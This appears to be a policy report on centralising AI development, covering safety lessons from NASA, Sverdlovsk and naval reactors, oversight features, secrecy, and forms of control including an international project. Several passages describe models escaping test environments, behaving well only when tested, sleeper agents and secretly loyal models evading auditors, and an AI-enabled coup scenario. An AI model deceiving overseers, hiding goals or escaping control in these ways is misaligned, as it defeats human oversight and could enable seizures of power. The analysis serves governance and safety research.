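The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA managers had seen foam strikes for 22 years and had come to regard them as a maintenance matter. When engineers wanted photographs of the damage in orbit, managers saw no need for them. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the investigators found that this was not true in practice. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that they also had no confidence that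 "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

Managers of an AI project would face the same temptation each time a model misbehaved without doing serious harm. After twenty harmless escapes from a test environment, they might see another as routine.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, most of whom lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, heard from colleagues that technicians had removed a clogged filter and nobody had recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

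Only the army and the security services could oversee the laboratory. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons and could not admit that the work existed, so no outsider could inspect it. Officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, the KGB confiscated medical records, and doctors had to treat patients without knowing about the leak. Two pathologists hid tissue samples, which later helped prove that the victims had inhaled the spores. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

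The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is good evidence of what can happen when the only people able to investigate an accident are those it would embarrass. The Soviet cover-up delayed the truth for more than a decade and made it harder for doctors to help the victims. So many deaths would be harder to hide in a democracy, and one accident cannot show how often an American project would have accidents.

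### Why naval reactors did better

The example that most favours supporters is Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy organisation that has run American nuclear propulsion since 1948. By 2003, its reactors had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

NASA (2003) studied Naval Reactors for lessons it could use itself, and found that the programme had built safety into every job so thoroughly that it did not need a separate safety office. All the relevant technical managers, as well as the programme manager, had to agree to critical decisions. Leaders encouraged staff to report bad news, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, they had to make sure that someone examined it critically. Directors serve for at least eight years, which makes it easier to put long-term safety ahead of a deadline.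 More than 5,000 staff had taken a course on the Challenger accident.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was particularly concerned with who could waive a rule. In the Navy's programmes, only technical experts who were not responsible for cost or schedule could do so, while NASA's shuttle managers were responsible for waivers, cost and schedule together. The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a separate organisation that checks US Air Force rockets before launch. Air Force launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The rockets and their operators also differed, so the checks probably explain only part of the gap.

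Naval Reactors had advantages that an AI project would lack. It worked with a few long-standing contractors on a technology whose physics people understood. The Navy could also learn from disaster, whereas an AI project might not survive its first one. Two months after losing the submarine Thresher and 129 men in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme that protects submarines against flooding.

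Even the reactors' record of 5,500 reactor-years without an accident cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a rate of one accident in about 1,800 reactor-years. American regulators want the designers of civilian reactors to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, so the designers have to rely on engineering analysis as well as experience. An AI project would start with very little experience or engineering analysis to rely on.

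### Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds them useful in one way, as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas an AI model causes harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to the public release of a model that anyone can use and improve.

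A centralised project that released nothing would avoid most of the harm Gibbons describes, which would make nuclear weapons a closer comparison. It would also worsen the problem of sole control, since one government would hold the technology that several chief executives hold now.

Because AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recommends learning from efforts to control cyberattacks, biological weapons and the use of outer space rather than nuclear weapons. This counts more against a non-proliferation policy than against the safety lessons from naval reactors, which concern how one organisation runs itself.

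The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts analogies between AI and the nuclear arms race because they comfort people. People know the world got through that race, so the comparison suggests that AI will turn out well too. Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, thinks some of the crucial dynamics are the same, because AI developers justify building something they consider extremely dangerous with arguments much like those of the atomic scientists. The two views are compatible, since similar motives could lead to a different outcome this time.

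People who call for an AI Manhattan Project may also leave out the most useful part of nuclear history, which is that American nuclear researchers during the Cold War devised the first formal methods for analysing risks and deciding which were acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race with China now serves as an excuse for abandoning those methods.

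The lessons from nuclear safety that apply best to AI are about organisation. Safety staff need their own budget, the power to refuse, and a quick way to reach the people in charge. The engineering lessons apply less well because some AI models can already tell when they are being tested and could behave better only during the test, which a reactor cannot do.

### How a safer project could work

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government project could reduce these risks, without taking a position on whether one should exist. She names three priorities: assess how difficult alignment is, keep the option of changing course, and plan for what happens after AGI. As part of that plan, leaders would need a way to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away their rivals' sovereignty. If that proves impossible, she wants them to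 put diplomacy ahead of the advantage.

The project has to assess alignment continuously, because it may get no second chance if it builds a system it cannot control. Suppose its risk team expects that in 12 months the project will have an AI that outperforms its own researchers, and that in 18 months it will have reliable ways to supervise that AI. The project is six months behind on safety. If the team repeats the estimate three months later and still expects to need 18 months, safety research has made no progress, and the project should slow down.

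Testers can use existing models to study part of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. Non-experts supervise an AI on tasks they can't do themselves, and experts then check how many of its mistakes the non-experts missed. This shows whether a method of supervision works when the AI is modestly more capable than its supervisors, but a much more capable AI might also try to deceive them. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that if nobody can develop reliable tests in time, that alone should trigger a pause.

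She proposes seven safety features and suggests who would be responsible for each. The accidents at NASA and Sverdlovsk suggest how several of them could fail:

| Feature | Who would do it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Technical teams, to the Board, senior officials and auditors | Leaders learn of a dangerous ability from an accident |
| Pauses | Any technical worker or the president, through a person on duty | Nobody ever stops a run, or stopping one takes hours |
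| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts with powers from Congress | The Board approves everything, or training starts before it votes |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general and a separate risk team | Auditors find no faults, but serious incidents keep coming as a surprise |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Analysts outside the teams that build the AI | Estimates of Chinese progress rise whenever the project wants money |
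| Verification research | A national laboratory, with help from Nvidia | Leaders want a treaty but cannot check compliance |
| A plan for automated research | Safety teams, with the Board's approval | AI systems change the project's code faster than people can review it |

Under the reporting rules, technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever they increased effective computation by a set factor or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

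Staff with less urgent worries could use a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, has to settle technical disputes. Someone else could present the case so that the objector stays anonymous.

The pause rules go further than most companies' policies. A junior engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could have the run stopped at once by calling one person on duty. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the pause to auditors within the hour, and the Board would have the final say over a long pause.

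A spy or a nervous employee could hold the project back by using the power to stop an operation, but short false alarms would waste little time. If each of 1,000 staff had a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, and each alarm stopped work for an hour, the project would lose about ten hours. The harder problem is creating a culture in which staff feel able to use this power. NASA also told its staff that they could stop an operation, but permission alone was not enough.

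The Board would have to approve a model before and after pre-training, before the project used it internally, and before anyone gave it new permissions. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. Going ahead would require a supermajority vote. Congress would have to make the Board's decisions binding. This would give the Board more power than the body that inspects American nuclear weapons facilities, whose recommendations the government can reject. The shuttle accidents suggest that Congress should also fund the Board and the auditors separately from the project.

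Choosing the Board's members would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so an eminent AI researcher may not be qualified to judge that risk. She proposes recruiting from independent research groups and from people who test defence technology.

Automated research could make all of these checks ineffective. If AI systems made the project work 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review each week's work. She therefore wants a hard limit on how much the project can speed up.

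Her most important conclusion is that a project that obeyed the rules would probably have to pause, because nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. She accepts that this would delay AGI. That is awkward for supporters of a race, since a single long refusal by the Board could use up the project's whole lead over China.

### What secrecy costs

A project that publishes its model weights or best training methods gives away its lead, so some secrecy is unavoidable. But secrecy is less effective than it looks. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* reports that the Soviet Union had at least three successful spies at Los Alamos. The project had more success hiding the dangers of uranium from its own workers at Oak Ridge than hiding the bomb from the Soviet Union.

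If a government project were classified, outside checks on its safety would probably be the first to suffer. Much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from companies' own reports and from outside testers such as METR. Reviewers of a classified project would need security clearances, and those chosen might hesitate to criticise a project that controlled their access. Researchers elsewhere could not repeat its experiments or learn from its mistakes.

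Warnings from staff would also become rarer in a government project. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly" (Philbrick, 2026). His warning revealed no technical secrets, but someone with a security clearance could be prosecuted for supporting such a warning with classified evidence.

The law gives whistleblowers only limited protection. It covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

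*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that governments keep some of the benefits of openness by publishing their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, while keeping their capabilities secret. An independent body would set standards, and developers would have to disclose alignment failures. The paper argues that sharing alignment methods makes everyone safer without putting the developer at a strategic disadvantage, because these methods do not help a rival build stronger models.

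The proposal has several weaknesses:

- *Alignment and capability overlap.* Training models on human feedback makes them both safer and more useful. The proposal accepts this and suggests removing the sensitive details, or putting up with a small loss where that is impossible. But then publication does have a strategic cost.
- *A rival could misuse an obedient AI.* Better alignment methods would also help a hostile government make its weapons or surveillance systems follow orders.
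- *Published tests lose value.* Developers could train their models to pass them, and models might learn from public descriptions how monitoring works.
- *Security agencies would resist.* The proposal admits that they would not publish voluntarily, so it needs a legislature willing to force them before the secrecy becomes entrenched.

These objections are good reasons to publish selectively. Publishing reports of past failures and tools for examining a model's internal processes would probably do a lot of good and give away little. A project could keep some of its tests private and let outsiders with security clearance run them. Methods that make a model much more capable would stay secret. An independent body should decide the doubtful cases, because a project's managers could easily classify a result just because it was embarrassing.

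### What to ask before each larger training run

An overseer should be able to answer these questions before the project trains a more powerful model, and should withhold approval if the answers are missing or vague:

- What does the project expect the new model to be able to do, and how accurate was its forecast for the last one?
- When will the project have AI that its staff cannot supervise with present methods, and when will better methods be ready?
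- What is the estimated chance of catastrophe from this run, who checked the figure besides the people who want to go ahead, and what is the total once earlier runs are included?
- Which results would stop the run, who can stop it, and how long did that take in the last drill?
- Which staff object, and what happened to the last person who did? If nobody objects, who has looked for reasons to?
- Which known faults has the project started to treat as normal, and what evidence shows that they are harmless?
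- Who pays the people who reviewed the safety case, and can the project's managers dismiss them?
- What has secrecy kept from the staff or outside reviewers that they would need to know to spot a danger?
- How good is the evidence that a rival is close behind, and would the project still start this run now if the rival were two years behind?
- If the model escapes or somebody steals its weights, who acts in the first hour?

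## Which form of central control limits abuse of power

An AI project that never has an accident could still do great harm, because an AI that reliably follows orders will also follow bad ones. A president could use it against political opponents, or the project's director against the president. The boards, auditors and pause rules that protect against accidents also help prevent such abuse, but only as long as the people they restrain cannot remove them.

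### What a merger does to everyone else

Hadshar and Davidson's tentative verdict against centralisation rests on several ways in which a merger would concentrate power.

A merger removes the competitors who could expose wrongdoing. Staff at a rival lab understand frontier models well enough to notice when one has a problem, and their employer gains customers by saying so. If a company has secretly trained its model to favour its owner, and each of four rivals has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding out, the chance that at least one does is 76 per cent. After a merger, there may be nobody outside the project with the skill to look. This figure overstates the benefit of competition, since labs that use the same tests would miss the same tricks. Hadshar and Davidson also note that fierce competition can give a chief executive an excuse to skip internal checks.

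A merger also reduces everyone else's access to advanced AI, because it removes the competition that makes companies sell good models quickly and cheaply. A reader of Forethought's essay objected that a single project would still have a strong incentive to sell, because it could charge far more than its models cost to run. A co-author replied that the project could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best ones to entrench its position. Courts, newspapers, opposition parties and smaller countries would then have much weaker AI than the project, and would struggle to check what it told them.

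Finally, a merger ties the project more closely to the executive. Any frontier developer will probably work with the government, but a president can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project gains access to the state's other resources, and the project and the state become less independent of each other.

The harm from merging AI companies depends on how concentrated power would be without the merger. If only two companies would survive otherwise, merging them concentrates power less than merging six would, although it still removes the last outside check. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI-assisted weapons are a serious danger but objects that a few private companies are starting to decide who can work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

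The conclusion also depends on how likely humans are to lose control of AI, a risk Hadshar and Davidson put below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a slower, more careful project. One reader argued roughly this, saying that almost any group of humans in charge would be better than none. Hadshar and Davidson replied that some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction, and that centralisation might worsen the race with China and so fail to reduce the risk of losing control.

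### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the worst outcome that concentrated power could lead to, a coup. Even dictators need soldiers to obey them and officials to carry out their policies, and some of those people may refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience them, partly because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that can replace soldiers and officials removes the need for their cooperation.

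Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier:

- *Open loyalty to one person.* A president could argue that military robots should obey their commander-in-chief. If developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order.
- *Secret loyalty.* A project's director could have a model trained to serve the director while appearing to serve everyone. That model could help build the next one and pass the loyalty on, until it reached systems that the army used.
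- *Exclusive access.* A few people might be the only ones with AI that excels at hacking, political strategy or weapons design. They could take over an army's robots by hacking them, or secretly build weapons of their own.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. A director who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model would currently need colleagues to do a lot of technical work, and they would probably notice. Once AI systems do that work, the director will no longer need those colleagues.

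In one of the paper's scenarios, the US government centralises AI development in 2030. The project's director gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has every later model made secretly loyal to him. Outside organisations test the models but don't detect the secret loyalty, because the project is far ahead of them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the army's robots surround the White House. Because a president could lose power this way, elected leaders have a selfish reason to want safeguards.

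Most of these routes need AI far more capable than today's, and some also need armies to use fully autonomous weapons widely. A leader with much better AI than anyone else could take a slower route that requires less, using the AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and enforce neglected laws against opponents. No single step would look like a coup, so people would find it harder to decide when to resist.

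Centralisation makes most of these routes easier. A single project would know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties, so outsiders would have to rely on its own audits. The AI systems that ran those audits might also be disloyal. The army would also depend on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues accept that centralisation could reduce other dangers, such as racing and theft, but they recommend avoiding it unless it is needed to reduce them.

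Their advice on access is useful whichever form a government chooses. Terrorists can use a dangerous capability if everyone has access to it, and the risk of a coup is very high if only one person does. Both risks stay fairly low if several vetted groups share access, such as auditors, safety institutes and officials from more than one branch of government, and more than one of them monitors how the capability is used. Preventing proliferation therefore does not require giving one person sole control.

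### The case against a single dominant project

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that a dominant project would be troubling even without a coup. The title refers to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts whoever uses it.

Part of the objection is that a project with enough power to take over the world would be illegitimate, because everyone else would live at its mercy however kind it was, just as a slave with a benevolent master is still a slave. Cotton-Barratt thinks an international coalition would be better, but that it might still be illegitimate if its citizens had not agreed to it.

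Power also corrupts. People and organisations behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't, and someone with enough power no longer feels that pressure. Subordinates hide bad news from them, and ambitious people compete to join them. With three projects instead of one, two could punish a third that behaved badly, and competition would give the rest of the world better AI for holding all three to account. But the projects might collude, and then having three would help much less.

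Cotton-Barratt deliberately leaves out the arguments for centralisation and accepts that it may be the best option. The account of corruption is persuasive, but it applies fully only to a project that no longer needs anyone else. A project faces plenty of outside pressure while it still depends on Congress for money, on foreign factories for chips and on staff who can resign. That pressure weakens as AI replaces the staff and brings in the money.

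### Whether constitutional limits would hold

Supporters of a national project reply that democracies already control dangerous institutions. Civilians command the American armed forces, Congress funds them, courts can rule their actions illegal, and voters can replace the president. Aschenbrenner relies on this record, saying that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

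The case for government oversight is strongest when the alternative is a private monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that companies did not design their boards to govern political power. A chief executive with a superintelligent AI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. An elected government at least has institutions with a long history of restraining rulers.

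But those institutions have sometimes failed. In the 1980s, Congress used the Boland Amendment to bar funding for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. As Common Dreams recounts, the Reagan administration still sent them money from secret arms sales to Iran. The scheme came out in 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured an American crew member, and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. Several officials later faced trial. The threat of prison would not have deterred an AI system arranging the same payments, and the system would have reported them to Congress only if its developers had trained it to.

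*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a national project to build superintelligence quickly in the United States, but concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and calls for robust oversight. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such oversight. Companies in a competitive market have to offer good terms to survive. A monopoly doesn't face that pressure, so its good terms depend on a policy that somebody can reverse.

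In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that new laws are necessary but not enough, because an executive with superintelligence would be too strong for unaided legislators and judges. Fisher wants them to use AI for oversight. That would help only if their AI came from outside the project they were checking.

The American record is therefore good evidence that constitutional limits would restrain a project in its early years, while it still needed many people's cooperation, but weak evidence about a project that no longer needed it. For a limit to remain effective at that stage, it needs to give people the project does not control something physical, such as a share of the data centres or a key to the weights.

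### Six forms of control

Most proposals for central control come in several versions. The table shows a typical version of each, ordered roughly from least to most centralised. The international row follows MacAskill's proposal.

| Form | Who controls the weights | Who can stop a training run | Who gets access | Main protection against abuse | Cost in speed or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
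| Licensed firms | Each firm | The firm or the licensing body | Every firm's customers | Rivals can expose each other | Racing continues in part, and thieves have several targets |
| Licensed firms with government evaluators inside | Each firm | The firm, or the licensing body on the evaluators' advice | Every firm's customers, after the evaluators | Rivals, plus inspectors who see unreleased models | Some delay, and more people know secrets |
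| Public-private consortium | The joint venture | Its board, or the government under the contract | Partners and government first | Partners can refuse to change the contract | Time lost in merging, and fewer independent ideas |
| Pre-training-only project | The project | The project or its overseers | Customers of many companies | The project may not sell products or lobby | Less contact with users, and more ways to leak |
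| State-run project | A government agency | The executive | Whoever the executive chooses | Congress, courts and whistleblowers | Bureaucracy, but probably the best security |
| International project | Founding countries, each with a part | The US by majority vote, or founders with kill switches | Members, and other countries that obey the rules | Allies' votes, keys and switches | Slower decisions, and more countries to secure |

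Under the two licensing forms, several firms still do their own pre-training, so these forms are not centralised in the narrow sense. They also protect best against abuse, because people outside any one project can still build a comparable model and use it to examine that project's model. A government should give up that protection only to gain something licensing cannot provide.

The reader who raised monopoly prices on the Forethought page also pointed out that one project is easier to stop than many, because fewer people need convincing. All the forms with a single project share this advantage, but it only helps if those people are willing to stop.

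### Licences and inspectors

Licensing can itself be abused, because whoever grants the licences has power over every firm. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* warns that a government or regulator that forces its way into AI development could itself become the centre of power. It adds that an automated firm may be easier to seize because it has fewer essential employees who could resist. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which proposes ways to oversee large numbers of interacting AI agents, similarly warns that anyone who captured the central enforcement machinery could disable it or use it as a weapon.

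A government can reduce this danger by narrowing the licensing body's discretion. The body could publish its criteria, decide by a fixed deadline and let firms appeal to a court. The body should have no power to change what a model is trained to do. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests letting independent oversight bodies subpoena documents while public, private and open-source developers continue to compete.

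Placing government evaluators inside firms gives the licensing body better information. Davidson and colleagues want auditors who look for secret loyalties to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code and the record of every change to it. They also want information about AI capabilities to reach legislators from all the major parties. An inspector who reports only to the president might help the president obtain a secretly loyal model instead of exposing one.

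### A consortium

A public-private consortium, such as the joint venture of leading labs that Aschenbrenner imagines, would leave its private partners some independence from the state. Davidson and colleagues prefer such partnerships to nationalisation because a government cannot change the terms of a contract on its own.

One precedent is COMSAT, the company Congress created in 1962 to set up a satellite communications system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), telecommunications companies owned half its shares and the general public owned the other half. Six directors represented the companies, six represented the public, and the president appointed only three. A board like this would make it hard for a president to take over an AI consortium quietly. It would do less to stop the president and the partners from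 abusing the technology together, and the merger would have removed the competitors best able to notice it.

### Following a model through a pre-training-only project

A reader on the Forethought discussion page suggests details for Hadshar and Davidson's pre-training-only project. Besides pre-training and safety testing, the project could do any further training those tasks require, including training its models to do AI research. It would supply more than five private companies, but could not sell directly to the public or spend money on political lobbying. Outsiders would monitor it closely.

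Suppose overseers must approve any training run that uses more than ten times the effective computation of the last one. The project could use four times as many chip-hours and a method that makes each one three times as productive. Effective computation would rise twelvefold, but overseers who counted only chip-hours would see a fourfold increase. The project could also train the model in instalments, each below the limit. The overseers would need to estimate the effect of better methods and add up all the training a model had received.

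Somebody could insert a secret loyalty into the model during training. The project can make this harder by dividing the work between teams and having several people review all the code. It can also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store copies in different places, which would reveal any later change but not tampering during training.

Safety testing creates a different opportunity for abuse. Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, so a few people will have unrestricted use of the most capable AI in the country. A senior official could demand the same access on national security grounds and call it an evaluation. Requiring two independent organisations to approve each use, and logging what the model does, would make such misuse harder to hide.

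The largest gap in the design is that it lets the project use its models as AI researchers. The project could spend months using a new model to build a better one without selling anything or breaking a rule. If automated research raised effective computation tenfold every two months, and companies received each model after a six-month safety review, they would always be a factor of a thousand behind. A time limit on sharing is therefore a weak protection when progress is fast. A stronger rule would bar the project from starting its next large training run until the companies, or at least several vetted groups, had received the last model.

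When the project shares the model, it can either give companies the weights or let them adapt the model through its own servers. Giving six companies the weights would leave a thief with seven targets instead of one. Keeping the weights is more secure, but lets the project see what the companies are doing and cut them off. Cotton-Barratt regards this kind of single control point as the main problem with centralisation, and hopes careful oversight will keep the companies on an equal footing. The project could evade a rule on equal treatment by giving a favoured company earlier access, faster service or more technical help. Published prices and simultaneous access would reduce this favouritism, as long as a body outside the project heard complaints.

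The companies then adapt the model and compete to sell it, which keeps prices low and lets customers change supplier. This choice of suppliers may give a false sense of security, because every product is built on the same model. An army might buy from three companies to protect itself against a secret loyalty and get the same one from all three. Davidson and colleagues make this point about military suppliers in general, and want the AI systems behind military equipment to come from more than one AI project.

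The design therefore limits commercial power well, because the project cannot charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits for politics. It is much less effective against a director or president who wants political power, because the most capable models stay inside the project. A second pre-training project would help by giving auditors an independent project to compare with the first. In a later exchange about the essay on the Forethought page, a co-author who had become more worried about racing wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

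### A fully state-run project

In a state-run project, a government agency employs the researchers and owns the weights. This form probably offers the best protection against theft, and a president who wanted to slow development could order it directly. Its weakness is that the same chain of command lets one person order the project to skip a test or to train a model that puts the president's instructions above the law.

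Congress and the courts would still have authority over the project, but they would depend on the executive for most of their information about it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* includes a power grab from inside the project among the crises that officials should plan for. The people who carry out such a plan must not report to the suspects. Congress could, for instance, give control of some data centres to officials whom the president cannot dismiss, though a court might find that unconstitutional.

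The other weakness is that no institution inside the country is stronger than the government. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the government could take control of a private company that was becoming too powerful, but only other countries could restrain a government-led project. They could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. These are dangerous or clumsy ways to restrain an ally, which is one reason to give other countries a formal role from the beginning.

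### An international project

MacAskill describes such a role in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside it.

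His draft treaty would initially limit training runs to 10^27 operations. Members could exceed this limit only with the project's approval, and with inspections to verify that the model could not automate much of AI research. Non-members that obeyed the same limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

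The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and could settle most questions alone, which MacAskill thinks is necessary to get it to join. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, including decisions to deploy a model, release its weights or set limits on whose orders it obeys. MacAskill wants those limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

The protection this gives depends on how the votes are counted. The other eight founders would hold a combined 15 per cent, so if every share counted, they and the United States would have 67 per cent, barely enough to pass a major decision. But companies can buy up to 23 per cent of the shares and get no vote. If they bought all 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or about 67.5 per cent, and could pass major decisions by itself. MacAskill's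 summary of the plan closes this gap by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders. His draft treaty omits this requirement, and anyone who adopts the plan should restore it.

MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides voting. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them between the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. He suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, in which each founder holds one point on a curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the curve and recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it.

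These physical controls are the plan's best feature, because they would still work if the American government ignored the treaty. But a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, so somebody who seized the building while the model was running might not need the other founders' points. The kill switches are meant to prevent this, but MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept them. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Nine governments would also be slower than one and harder to protect from spies. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

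The United States has accepted limits of this kind before, in Intelsat. Intelsat's first agreements, signed in 1964, gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. On some questions this requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so that Europe could not block them for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The United States also promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent.

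Intelsat is a weaker precedent for limiting abuse of power. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up later influence in return for control of the early decisions. Armed forces also had their own satellites, and nobody could use Intelsat to dominate the other members. With AGI, the American lead might grow after the treaty came into force, and the United States would then have little reason to give up control when the treaty was renegotiated. MacAskill's draft would allow up to five years after AGI to reach a permanent agreement. The allies' bargaining power is greatest well before that, while American companies still need Dutch machines to make their chips, so the allies would have to secure the switches and keys before the project trained its first model.

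## When to centralise and when to stop

Kill switches and shared keys must be ready before a project trains its first model, so a government has to choose its strategy while it is still guessing about alignment, the race and its rivals. It can limit the harm from a wrong guess by committing in stages and deciding in advance what would make it stop.

### The strategy table

Martin and colleagues compare their three strategies by how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. They date its arrival from the first AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Their heat map, read together with their explanation of it, gives these preferences:

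| Time to transformative AI | Easy alignment (levels 1–3) | Moderate (levels 4–7) | Very hard (levels 8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | SA, or GM if only about three years remain | SA or GM | GM |
| 5–20 years | CD | CD with strict oversight, or SA at levels 5–6 | GM, especially under ten years |
| Over 20 years | CD | CD | CD |

They leave CD out of the top row because they expect companies and states to race or cheat when so little time remains. They keep it in the bottom row even where alignment is very hard, partly because a campaign for a moratorium would use up its political support decades too early.

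The table assumes that all three strategies are feasible, although Martin and colleagues think governments are least likely to adopt GM. It also assumes that the reader has no initial preference among the three. Someone who expects SA to cause a war should rate it lower in every cell, though it will still look less bad where alignment is easy and time is short. The table therefore shows which way each variable shifts a judgement, but it is not enough by itself to justify recommending a project.

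The top row matters most now. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments step in. Anyone who finds that plausible has to choose between SA and GM, and the choice depends on how hard alignment is.

### A comparison under uncertainty

Each cell treats that difficulty as known. A government could instead assign probabilities to it and take an average. All the numbers in this illustration are invented, and a "good outcome" means the world avoids both catastrophe and lasting tyranny.

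| Chance of a good outcome | Easy | Moderate | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA, if the project wins | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| CD | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GM, if it holds | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

If h is the chance that alignment is very hard, and the easy and moderate cases are equally likely, then SA's overall chance is (0.8 + 0.6) × (1 − h)/2 + 0.1h, or 0.7 − 0.6h. The same calculation gives 0.625 − 0.525h for CD and 0.575 − 0.075h for GM.

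SA does best when h is zero. But GM loses little as h rises, because it does not depend on anyone solving alignment soon. GM overtakes CD when h reaches about 11 per cent and SA when h reaches about 24 per cent.

Those figures assume that the project wins the race. At an h of 20 per cent, SA is worth 0.58 if it wins, against 0.52 for CD and 0.56 for GM. If losing leaves a 0.2 chance of a good outcome, the project needs about a 95 per cent chance of winning to beat GM and 84 per cent to beat CD. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, it scores 0.47 and comes last. Even if alignment were certain not to be very hard, the project would need an 85 per cent chance of winning to beat CD, so ruling out the hardest levels does little for a project whose lead is uncertain.

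Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Change | h at which GM overtakes a certain SA win | Chance of winning SA needs to beat GM, at h = 20% | Chance of winning SA needs to beat CD, at h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 95% | 84% |
| SA scores 0.5 instead of 0.6 if alignment is moderate | 16% | Cannot beat it | 94% |
| CD scores 0.5 instead of 0.4 if alignment is moderate | 24% | 95% | 95% |
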